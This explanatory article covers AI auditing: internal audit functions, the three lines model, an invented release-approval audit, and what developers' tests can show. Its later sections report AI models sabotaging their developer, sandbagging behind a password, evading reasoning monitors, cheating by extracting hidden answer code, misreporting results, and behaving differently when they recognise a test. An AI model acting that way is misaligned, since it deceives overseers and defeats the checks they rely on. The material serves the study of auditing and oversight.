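# Internal AI audits and industry collaboration in governing powerful AI models: what they can verify

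## What an AI audit is and what kinds of claim it can check

An AI audit is a structured check of a claim about an AI system or the company that built it. Someone who did not do the work being audited compares the claim with evidence and a standard. The practice borrows from finance, where an accounting firm examines whether a company has prepared its financial statements according to a recognised accounting standard. An AI audit may examine a model (the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude), the safeguards around the model, or how managers decide whether to release it.

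OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers of the most capable, or "frontier", models do much of this checking themselves. They test their own models, write their own release rules and publish their own accounts of the results. Outsiders mostly have to work from public information, which rarely shows the conditions under which a company ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad result (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, *Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many frontier developers have signed, requires each signatory to make someone responsible for assessing how well it manages systemic risks and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, 2025).

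### Audits, evaluations and assurance

An evaluation is a test that produces a measurement. For example, researchers might give a model a set of virology questions and score its answers. An audit checks whether the evidence, which may include such measurements, supports a claim. People in the field often use the two terms interchangeably, but the difference matters. *Audit Cards* (2025) describes an evaluation as the assessment run on a model during an audit. Developers can also run evaluations without an audit, and most do so constantly.

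Papers define "audit" differently. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes audits of models as consisting of evaluations and red teaming (attempts by testers to make a system misbehave), and accepts that developers may conduct them on their own models. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) keeps "audit" for technical examinations and prefers "assurance" for the combination of technical and process checks, partly because "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, applies a stricter test, which requires an independent auditor, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and an examination of risk across the whole system. Most of the audits in the review had no external, independent auditor, their criteria varied widely, and over 66% were concepts or proposals.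 The review concludes that they look more like evaluations. When a company's document mentions an audit, it therefore helps to look for the claim, the standard and the name of whoever did the checking.

An audit produces assurance, which is an evidence-backed statement, with a stated degree of confidence, that a company's claims or controls hold. Accountants distinguish "limited" assurance from "reasonable" assurance, which implies more confidence, and Brundage and colleagues extend the idea to four levels for frontier AI. Limited assurance takes a few weeks or months and relies heavily on what the company supplies. Moderate assurance, their counterpart to "reasonable", takes months at least and adds internal documents, staff interviews and deeper access to the systems. Audits at either level may catch honest errors but are less likely to catch fraud. The two higher levels, which address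 deliberate deception, were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026.

A control is a measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a failure, such as a limit on who can use a model, a monitor that flags suspicious requests, or a rule that a named executive must approve each release. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards; Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before public release. Audits should cover it because a model can do harm even if it is never released, for instance if someone steals it or employees misuse it.

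### Who does the checking

Auditors in many industries classify checks by the checker's relationship to the organisation being checked. In a first-party check, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party check, the examiner has its own stake in the result, as when a customer inspects a supplier. A developer testing a competitor's model fits this category best. In a third-party check, the examiner is independent of both parties.

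For AI, the third parties include private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, and public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Researchers differ on which auditors count as external. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2024) counts an auditor as external if it does not belong to the organisation under audit. He notes that other researchers count an auditor as internal if it has a contract with that organisation, which would make METR an internal auditor of the companies that commissioned its work. METR does not regard itself as an auditor.

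"Internal audit" also has two meanings. Loosely, it is any audit a company does on itself. In corporate governance, it is a particular team, the internal audit function, which examines risk management and reports to the board of directors rather than to the managers it checks. The standard account of where that team fits in an organization is the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets the profession's standards.

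The Three Lines Model grew out of an older scheme called the "three lines of defense", which spread widely after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The IIA recast the scheme in a position paper (IIA, 2020), which it has since replaced with a revised version dated 8 July 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*). According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the revision keeps the core structure.

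The first line does the work and is responsible for the risks that come with it. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this to AI companies, where responsibility starts with a project's research lead or a product manager and ends with an executive such as the chief technology officer. The second line provides expertise on risk, and monitors and challenges the first line. A safety team that tests models and can dispute a release belongs to the second line. The same team does first-line work when it trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and the IIA allows the two roles to blend. In both roles, the safety team is part of management. According to the IIA's 2020 paper, the second line is "never fully independent from management", whatever its reporting lines.

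Internal auditors form the third line. They make no management decisions and do not give assurance on anything they are, or recently were, responsible for. An internal auditor who helped design a company's bioweapons test could not then vouch for it.

The board sits above all three lines. It appoints and dismisses the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and can meet the auditors without executives in the room. The board needs the auditors because its non-executive members work part-time and depend on what executives choose to tell them. Schuett describes two reports that should reach the board together, one from the chief risk officer on how large the risks are and one from the head of internal audit on how far to trust that assessment.

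An internal auditor works on the third line but performs a first-party check, because the company pays her and she reports to its board. Her verdict remains self-assessment, however independent she is of the research team.

Schuett's 2022 article collects the standing objections to the three-lines model. The second line may see only what the first line chooses to share, and with several layers of oversight, everyone may assume that someone else is handling the problem. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. He also found no public evidence that AI research companies or big technology firms had adopted it, so the placement of teams above is a proposal for how a developer could divide the work.

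### Four kinds of claim

Suppose a company announces that, before releasing its new model, it tested whether the model could help with biological weapons. A reader can draw four different claims from this announcement.

| Kind of claim | What the announcement then means | Standard for the check |
|---|---|---|
| The company followed its procedure | We ran the tests that our rules require, at the time they require them | The company's safety framework |
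| The control works | Our safeguards stop the model from giving such help | A limit on how often the safeguards may fail |
| The model has or lacks a property | The model could not give such help even without safeguards | A defined level of dangerous capability |
| The remaining risk justifies the decision | Releasing the model was acceptable | A stated tolerance for risk |

The table lists claims from the easiest to verify to the hardest, an order devised for this reference. Gomez and colleagues instead sort audits by whether they examine the model, the technical and organisational systems around it, or the company's governance. An auditor can use their categories to decide where to look and the table to judge what she can conclude.

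**Procedure.** An auditor can check most of this claim from records. She needs the version of the safety framework in force at the time, the dated logs of the test runs, the release checklist, and a record of who approved the release and on what information. She also needs to know which version of the model the testers used. Developers save many checkpoints, which are versions of a model at successive points in its training, and training may continue after a test, so the log may describe a different model from the one customers received.

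Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies for audits at the moderate level. Auditors would re-run a sample of the company's tests to confirm that they took place as described, use statistical signatures to check that the audited model matches the deployed one, and ask staff how decisions are made in practice. The word "release" also needs a clear definition. If employees had been using the model for weeks before the test, the announcement would be true of the public launch but not of deployment as Brundage and colleagues define it, which includes internal use.

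A company can pass all of this and still learn little about how dangerous its models are. Schuett warns that staff who face a costly pause have strong incentives to conclude that their safety measures are adequate, and may comply with the framework only superficially. The test the framework requires may also be easy to pass.

**Control.** Documents can show that a safeguard exists, but testers have to try to defeat it to find out whether it works. In the bioweapons example, they need skill, enough time, and access to the model as customers use it, with its filters running. They should also be able to switch the filters off to see how much the filters contribute. Records from live operation also matter, because alerts help only if someone reads them.

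The finding is a rate rather than a yes or no. Gomez and colleagues observe that refusals and classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers) miss a measurable share of what they should catch, and that assurance about them decays as attackers find new techniques. Assurance can also decay because a relaxed filter threshold or a newly enabled tool can change the risk while the underlying model stays the same. Brundage and colleagues call this problem configuration drift.

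The bioweapons test is itself a control that should block the release of a dangerous model. An earlier case in which a bad result delayed or changed a release would be good evidence that the control works. A long run of passes is weaker evidence, because a test that passes every model would produce the same record.

**Property.** It is harder to verify that a model lacks a dangerous ability than that it has one. One convincing demonstration can establish that a model is able to help with a dangerous step in making a weapon, but to establish that it cannot, an auditor must rule out that a better prompt, further training or added tools would have gotten it to help. Companies usually want to claim that the model lacks the ability, so property claims rank as harder to check than claims about controls.

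The auditor needs a version of the model with few or no safeguards, so that a refusal is not mistaken for ignorance. The auditor also needs the questions, the scoring rules, the full logs, and some reason to think that success on the questions predicts success in a laboratory. A virology quiz, for example, may measure recall when the real obstacle is skill at the bench. According to Schuett, a developer's own evaluations can go wrong because the developer never tested the relevant capability, because results do not carry over from test conditions to the real world, or because the people who built the model play down a worrying score. A sufficiently capable model might also underperform on purpose, which tests of behaviour alone would miss. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors access to the model's internal workings so that they can look for such underperformance.

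**Remaining risk.** Whether the company should have released the model depends on who might misuse it, how much harm they could do, what safeguards are in place and what else could go wrong. Even perfect answers to the other questions would not settle this. Companies usually address these risks in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. An auditor can test whether each step follows, whether the company left out contrary evidence, and whether the people who made the decision had seen the whole argument.

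An auditor must also examine more than the model a company announces. Brundage and colleagues describe how an audit can reach correct findings about the system it examined but still give a wrong picture of the company. The flagship product may be well guarded while a variant for one customer, or an internal research model with wider permissions, is not. Thieves who copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, could run it without the filters the auditor tested.

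Two obstacles would remain even with better access. First, many of the risks have no precedent, so estimates of their likelihood rest on forecasts rather than past events. Second, somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable. An auditor can hold a company to its stated tolerance, but evidence cannot show that the company chose the right level or that the choice was the company's to make.

Developers do not get the most assurance on the claims that are easiest to check. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that the assurance developers obtained consisted largely of security certifications and outside evaluations of particular capabilities and safeguards. They saw little evidence of assurance that companies comply with their own safety frameworks, although evidence for that claim should be the easiest to gather. Internal auditors, outside evaluators and rival developers each have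 different access and incentives. Which of the four claims can each of them verify, and does that affect what a company releases?

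## How an internal audit function works

Internal audit dates from the 1930s and is now standard in listed companies, finance and the public sector. An AI developer could follow most of the existing procedures and would mainly have to work out what to audit. Gomez and colleagues adapt the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards to AI developers and divide the work into five stages. Their examples are illustrative and do not come from real audits.

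### From a list of risks to a finding

The board appoints the head of internal audit, usually called the chief audit executive. In risk-based auditing, the team puts most of its effort into the areas where the most risk remains despite existing controls. A team that instead audited every department in rotation, or whatever a regulator asked for, could spend as much time on travel expenses as on the risk of someone stealing a model.

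The auditors begin by learning what the company wants to achieve and how much risk it says it will accept. They read strategic plans, board papers, regulatory filings and the safety framework.

They then draw up a risk register, which lists what could go wrong and scores each risk by likelihood and impact. In the sample register from Gomez and colleagues, three risks score 15: a catastrophic cyberattack by outside users of the model, the theft of its weights by a state, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A capability test that misses a dangerous ability scores 10, and employees' misuse of an unreleased model scores 8. Three of the five risks, including help with weapons, have no date for the last assessment, which at a real company would be a reason to schedule an audit.

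The third stage produces the "audit universe", a list of everything the team could audit. The auditors trace the steps by which a risk would turn into harm and mark each point where a control could interrupt them. For cyber misuse, these points include the test that should detect the model's ability to assist attacks before launch, the classifiers that block requests, the monitoring of live use, the team that responds to incidents and the release decision itself. One entry can address several risks, as incident response does.

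The chief audit executive uses this list to draft a plan, usually for the next 12 months, and the board or one of its committees approves it. The sample plan allots 100 days to auditing the cyber capability test, 100 to the classifiers and 80 to incident response, which together come to more than a year of one auditor's time.

In the last stage, the auditors carry out each audit and report on it. They check the design and operation of every control that the company relies on, meaning whether it would manage the risk if everyone followed it, and whether people do follow it and it works in practice. For example, a rule that an executive must approve each release may be well designed but still fail because staff don't wait for the approval.

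The auditors send their findings to both management and the board. In the sample finding, rated medium, the company had deleted conversation logs under its normal retention rules before investigators could use them. The auditors recommend keeping logs of flagged sessions for longer, perhaps 90 days. Managers respond with a plan and a deadline, and the report lists the information security team as responsible for fixing the problem. The auditors close the finding only after they have evidence of the fix.

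### A worked audit of release approval

Suppose a developer requires a named executive to approve every release. Before he signs, the testing team must give him its report on the model, and he must answer any written safety objection. Nobody inside or outside the company may use the model until he has signed. An internal auditor checks whether this approval process works as written. The company and its figures are invented, but several of the checks adapt tests that Gomez and colleagues suggest.

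The auditor starts with the design. She reads the rule and the approval form, and looks for ways an untested model could be approved even if everyone followed the rule. The form has a field for the model's name but not for the checkpoint the testers used. She notes the gap and moves on to the records.

The auditor needs a list of the past year's releases. She takes it from the logs of the system that makes models available to users, because the register of approvals would omit any release that nobody approved. The logs show 40 releases, and the register has 38.

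Her sample contains the two releases missing from the register, all four flagship launches, and eight releases that she picks at random from the remaining 34. For each of these 14 she requests:

- the signed approval, with the date and time
- the testing team's report as it stood when the executive signed
- any written objections, his replies and the minutes of the meeting
- the time at which the first user gained access
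- the digital fingerprints of the tested model and the released one (a fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file changes)

She also interviews the executive and some of the engineers, because people can fill in a form after the event.

The two unregistered releases turn out to be research models that teams had opened to several hundred employees without approval. The team leaders had thought the rule covered only public launches, although its text is not limited to them.

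The auditor finds that the executive signed one of the eight randomly chosen approvals the morning after users gained access. From this sample, she can say with 95% confidence only that between 1 and 16 of all 34 approvals were late. Because the signing and access times are in machine-readable records, she has a script compare them for every release, and it finds two more late approvals.

Everyone had completed the form correctly, but the fingerprints do not match for one of the flagship models. Its engineers had trained it for six more days after the test.

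The missing and late approvals are failures of operation, because people broke a rule that would have worked. In the flagship case, the design of the rule failed. Staff followed it and an untested version still reached customers, so telling them to follow the procedure more carefully would not have prevented this. Her report to management and the board's audit committee contains two findings.

| | Missing and late approvals | Approval not tied to a checkpoint |
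|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 2 of 40 releases had no approval; the executive signed 3 others after launch | Engineers changed a flagship model after its test, and the form did not show it |
| Failure | Operation | Design |
| Rating | High | High |
| Recommendation | Make the release system refuse any model without a signed approval | Record the tested model's fingerprint and compare it at launch |
| Owner | Head of infrastructure | Head of model testing |
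| Deadline | 60 days | 30 days |

Both owners report that they finished on time. The auditor tries to launch a dummy model without approval, and the system blocks it. She then checks every release in the following quarter. All the fingerprints match, and she closes the design finding. But one team had launched a model with an emergency override that nobody had told her about. She keeps the other finding open and tells the audit committee why.

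Even a clean result would not have shown that the testing team's report was right, or that the executive should have signed.

### Models, systems and governance

Gomez and colleagues compare audits of the model, the systems around it and governance. Most of the work on release approval belongs to the governance level. The model level includes safeguards such as classifiers, and the system level includes access limits, monitoring, incident response and the security of the weights. The three levels differ in how quickly findings go out of date, how much they cost to obtain and how much they delay releases.

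| Level | Decay of assurance | Cost | Delay to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Fast | High | High |
| System | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Slow | Low | Low |
| All three combined | Slow | High | Medium |

Model-level audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities. They require scarce specialists, and the company may have to repeat its tests and postpone a launch. The extra burden is smaller where outside evaluators already test models before release, because the company has set up access for them. These audits reveal little about whether a thief could copy the model's weights.

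Ordinary IT and security auditors can do much of the work at the system level. They examine controls in live use, so they can find out whether the company would notice a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), but they cannot tell how often jailbreaks succeed.

A governance-level audit relies mainly on interviews and documents, which makes it cheap. But a company can easily pass by having the right documents, whether or not it follows them. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax. It had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but attackers broke in through known software flaws that it had left unpatched.

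The ratings in the table are the paper's judgements, not measurements. The one for governance looks optimistic, because decision structures and rules change quite often at AI developers, whereas the paper reasons that decision structures rarely change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers, and both xAI and Google DeepMind revised theirs during the work. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a version of its framework that dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. After a company rewrites a rule, its board can learn little about what will happen next from an audit of compliance with the old one.

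### Staffing, timing and access

The EU code of practice lets developers choose who does the checking. An in-house team knows the company's systems and can see sensitive material without moving it elsewhere, but outsiders may doubt that a company can audit itself impartially. Recruiting auditors is also difficult, because the people who best understand the controls are often the ones who built them, and they would need a cooling-off period before auditing them.

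A developer could instead hire an outside firm to do all of its internal auditing. The audits would start sooner and use tested methods, but the developer would have to share more secrets with outsiders, who might not know how its teams work. The firm's independence would be doubtful if it also sold the developer consulting or software. A company can change this later. For example, the British bank Monzo outsourced its internal audit in 2018, moved to a mixed arrangement and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

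Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement, in which a permanent chief audit executive brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The company can then reserve its most sensitive material for its own staff. Their example is METR's review of a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would commit sabotage. METR worked mainly from Anthropic's responses to a detailed set of assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence directly. This protects secrets, but the outside specialists have to take the company's word about material they cannot see.

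An internal audit function must decide how often to revise its plan and how often to audit each area. The IIA requires a new risk assessment at least once a year and recommends a review every quarter. Revising the plan takes few resources beyond the chief audit executive's time, and the risks can change quickly. In August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people were still closely directing its model. By November it was reporting a state-sponsored campaign in which AI carried out most of the operation.

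Audits themselves require far more resources. Companies typically audit high-risk areas once a year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover roughly three of them. Quarterly audits would keep up with releases better, but they would repeatedly take safety staff away from their work, and the paper recommends them mainly after serious incidents or for the highest-risk areas. A rapid review can answer a narrow question in six to eight weeks, which is still about half the time between major releases, and it provides only limited assurance.

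Continuous auditing uses software to check records as they arrive, much as the script compared approval times with launch times. It is fast and requires little work from staff, but it needs investment and technical skill, it collects sensitive data in one place, and someone has to audit the software. It also works only for what a system records, so it can't detect that an executive signed without reading the report.

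An auditor's access determines which questions she can answer. Organisation charts, board minutes and policies show what a company intends. Written procedures show how its controls should work, so she can judge their design, but she needs interviews, incident records and system logs to judge whether they work that way in practice. If the invented developer had given its auditor only policies and procedures, she would have found the flaw in the approval form but none of the missing or late approvals. Gomez and colleagues point to Boeing's 737 MAX, where audits of the actual work found that staff systematically failed to follow procedures.

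Under IIA standards, auditors should have unrestricted access to whatever they need. But at an AI developer, every additional person with access to the model weights increases the risk of a leak. The paper suggests letting most auditors see only governance documents, while a few technical auditors work in a "clean room", a closed environment with no outside network and no way to copy data. Companies can also limit how long auditors have access and how many queries they make, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research read the hidden reasoning of two of its models. If a company still refuses technical access, the auditors should give only limited assurance and explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

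### Schuett's case for an audit team

Schuett argued in 2024 that developers should set up an internal audit function because their risks are hard to assess and their risk management is immature. Auditors could sit in on meetings to see whether staff take the safety framework seriously. They could challenge optimistic readings of test results and hire outside attackers to test the company's security.

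Schuett also thinks a board would make better decisions with its own source of information. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Directors reportedly believed he had withheld information from them. Schuett uses the episode to show how much can depend on what executives tell a board, but he admits that nobody can say whether internal auditors would have changed the outcome. They could have told the board whether to trust a risk report, but a dispute about the chief executive's candour goes well beyond that.

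Auditors could also receive complaints from employees. Suppose an engineer sees signs that a model is seeking power, and the research lead threatens to fire her if she speaks up. She could go to the auditors, who do not report to him and can take the matter to the board. This would keep sensitive information inside the company. Schuett notes that internal auditors do not typically handle such complaints.

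Schuett's first caveat is that internal audits can delay a model's release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods. If the board had then ordered improvements and a fresh assessment, the launch might have slipped by weeks or months. Schuett considers such delays good for society and possibly for the company, noting that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a demonstration. That example is weaker than it looks, because an audit plan built around weapons and stolen weights might never have covered a chatbot's factual errors.

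Another problem is that few people know both AI and internal auditing, so developers would have to train auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. When Schuett wrote, there was also no established method for them to learn. The field had not settled on best practices for frontier AI safety, and an auditor needs some standard to compare a company with.

Independence may be the hardest quality to secure. Executives can still influence auditors informally even when the auditors report to the board, and Schuett describes staying independent as a constant struggle for any internal audit team. He therefore wants outside auditors and testers as well, and eventually regulation. But a board that receives uncoordinated reports from several sources may grow tired of them or overlook a gap between them.

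Schuett cites research from other industries that links internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. These are associations, and well-run companies may simply be more likely to have good auditors. He had no comparable evidence from AI developers, because none appeared to have an internal audit function. He expected good publicity for the first developer to set one up, but also mentioned an old worry that organisations can care more about being seen to be audited than about the substance of the audit.

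### How many developers have committed to internal audit

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI searched for such commitments in the safety frameworks that twelve companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For internal audit, they looked for a body that gives independent assurance and has the power to review risks and controls.

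A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the subject, 10% if it only acknowledges it, 25% if it gives limited information and 50% if it covers the subject moderately but leaves important gaps. The higher scores are 75%, 90% and 100%. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency. The internal audit score measures how fully a document addresses the subject, not what share of its controls the company audits.

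Microsoft scored highest on internal audit, at 50%, because its framework falls under the company's wider governance procedures, which include independent internal audit. It is unclear from the text whether those auditors examine AI risks and controls or only compliance with procedure. G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 25%. It promises independent internal audits, but only to verify compliance with its policy. Anthropic also scored 25%, for internal compliance reviews and independent validation of some risk assessments, but it doesn't name an internal audit function. Google DeepMind and xAI scored 10% for mentioning reviews in general terms. The other seven companies, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver and Cohere, scored 0%.

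Only two of the twelve, Microsoft and G42, commit to internal audit by name, and neither clearly promises to check whether safeguards work. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. The overall ranking is a poor guide to internal audit commitments, since OpenAI came second, with 33%, despite scoring nothing for internal audit.

The scores could understate what companies do. Listed companies usually have internal auditors, so the zeros for Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA probably mean that their frameworks give those auditors no stated role in AI safety. The scores could also overstate it, because Stelling and colleagues assessed written promises and did not check whether the companies kept them.

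Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which the company has since replaced. It does not cover the February 2026 version or a separate compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025. Any developer that had created an audit team without mentioning it in its safety framework would still have scored zero.

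## What a company's tests can show about its model

The auditor in the invented example could establish when an executive had approved each release, but not whether the testing team's report on the model was right. Checking the report depends on what tests can show. Developers examine a model in four main ways. They test what it can do, test how it behaves, read the records of its training and use, and study the activity inside it. A system card, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards, usually draws on several of these methods.

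| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | Tasks and a way to score the answers | A success rate | The model can do at least this much |
| Behaviour test | Situations in which the model could misbehave | Transcripts and a failure rate | The model misbehaves, or rarely does so in situations like these |
| Review of records | Training data; transcripts from training, tests and staff use | Suspicious examples and incidents | Training rewarded a behaviour, or the model has already shown it |
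| Study of internals | The model's weights and its internal activity on chosen prompts | Patterns that accompany, say, deception | A suspicion deserves follow-up, even if the model's answers looked innocent |

If a developer worries that its model might sabotage the company's own work, a capability test would show whether the model codes well enough to hide a flaw. To test behaviour, the developer could ask the model to repair a broken safety monitor and then inspect the repair. The developer could also search the training data for examples that encouraged sabotage, and read transcripts of the model's coding work for staff.

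Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a plan to cause damage may appear there first. But a model can leave things out of this text. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI acknowledged in a system card that GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors of its reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did in some tests.

Researchers who study internals look for patterns in the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer. They may build a probe, a small program that learns to recognise the pattern that accompanies deception, or use a sparse autoencoder, which splits the model's activity into features that people can try to label. They can also strengthen or suppress a pattern, and if the model's behaviour changes, they have better evidence that the pattern affects it.

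### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the developer runs a behaviour test 10,000 times and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and a short calculation gives the highest rate that reasonably fits the result. If the model fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

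(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For 10,000 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.03%. At that failure rate, 100 million customer uses would mean 30,000 failures. To lower the bound to one failure in 100 million uses, the developer would need 300 million trials without a failure.

Even this modest guarantee rests on assumptions that tests of AI models often break, including that the trials are independent. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's pre-release audit of a model's behaviour generates about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. If transcripts that share an instruction always pass or fail together, Anthropic has about 700 independent trials rather than 2,100, and the bound after a clean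 run rises from 0.14% to 0.43%.

The calculation also assumes that whoever scores the trials notices every failure. If the scorer misses half of them, the bound doubles. Such misses are plausible. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) reviewed runs of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that an automated grader had marked as cheating. The model seemed so honest that the grader seemed to be wrong, but a closer reading showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own code.

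Most importantly, the trials have to resemble real use. Treutlein and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company. On general coding tasks with no link to Anthropic, the models' rate of blatant sabotage was close to zero. A developer could have run thousands of these tasks, computed a low upper bound on the sabotage rate and learned nothing about what the models would do inside the company. Random test prompts also differ from real use because people who want to defeat a safeguard keep trying and share whatever works.

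### When a model fails a capability test

A low score on a capability test may reflect the testers' methods or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) rather than the model's limits. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at the UK's AI Security Institute on how well specialists can detect sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two scored below their real ability on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

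The investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes. They classified only one of the five models correctly: they missed one of the two sandbaggers and labeled all three honest models as sandbaggers. Prompting did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, and the transcripts revealed little because the sandbaggers had learned to imitate a weaker model. The investigators then had another 80 hours in which they could also train the models. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagger. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, and the investigators still classified only two models correctly.

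That confusion matters less to a developer that only wants to know how dangerous a model could become, because it can use the higher score either way. But the example has to come from the task in question, since training on tasks where the model had not been hiding anything did not recover the ability. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a password lock may be easier to break than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals. If testers fail to draw out a capability, the developer can claim only that the methods they tried did not work.

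High scores can be hard to interpret as well. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate the length of task it could complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours) if it discarded the runs with cheating.

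METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in capabilities. A reader who saw only the conclusion might think it was based on METR's own test.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is in a test. If a model behaves differently once it recognises a test, developers cannot infer its failure rate in real use from its failure rate in the test, however many trials they run.

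In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts of both kinds and asked each model which were which. Their main score, the AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and among each company's models, the newest did best.

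A model that can recognize a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice spontaneously. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which the researchers did not check.

OpenAI has measured how often models write, without being asked, that they are in a test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared the reasoning six models wrote during a test of whether they respect warnings with the reasoning they wrote in similar real cases from OpenAI's programming tool. The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, depending on the model.

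Anthropic also looks for awareness of being tested that a model does not put into words. For Claude Mythos 5.2, one AI system examined the model's internal activity during its audit, and another scored how far awareness of the test had shaped what the model did. The scorer linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5, according to system card results quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). These percentages do not show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models are more aware, because the two companies' figures measure different things.

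A common fear about testing is that models behave better when they think someone is watching. In a test that tempted models to cheat, peralice added a sentence telling them that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research reported a similar pattern from experiments that directly changed models' awareness of being tested. Removing awareness increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it (Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*).

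Hsu and Arnesen found the opposite. All six OpenAI models did 10 to 37 percentage points worse in the test than in real use. Performance seemed to depend on what a model inferred the test was for. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it inferred that it should resist malicious instructions hidden in the material, which gave it a reason to ignore the warnings. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only roughly, but if their explanation is right, a developer cannot correct its test results by subtracting a fixed amount to account for models behaving better when observed.

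Some evidence also suggests that the effect is small. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that awareness has a limited effect on behaviour when models voice it. It also cites a 2025 study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied with requests in the two settings. Averages across older models are not much help with a new one, though. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, released about two months apart, reacted very differently to the same sentence. Developers would have to measure the effect for each model, and cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction for Mythos 5.2.

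More realistic tests would help, but models are getting better at recognising them. OpenAI has built simulations from real, anonymised conversations, but warns that an inconsistent reply from a simulated tool can still reveal that it is a test. If a model misbehaves less often in testing, it may have improved, or it may have learned to behave well when tested. This is why METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, which suggested that the company would notice worse tendencies too. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection.

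### Can auditors find a flaw they know nothing about?

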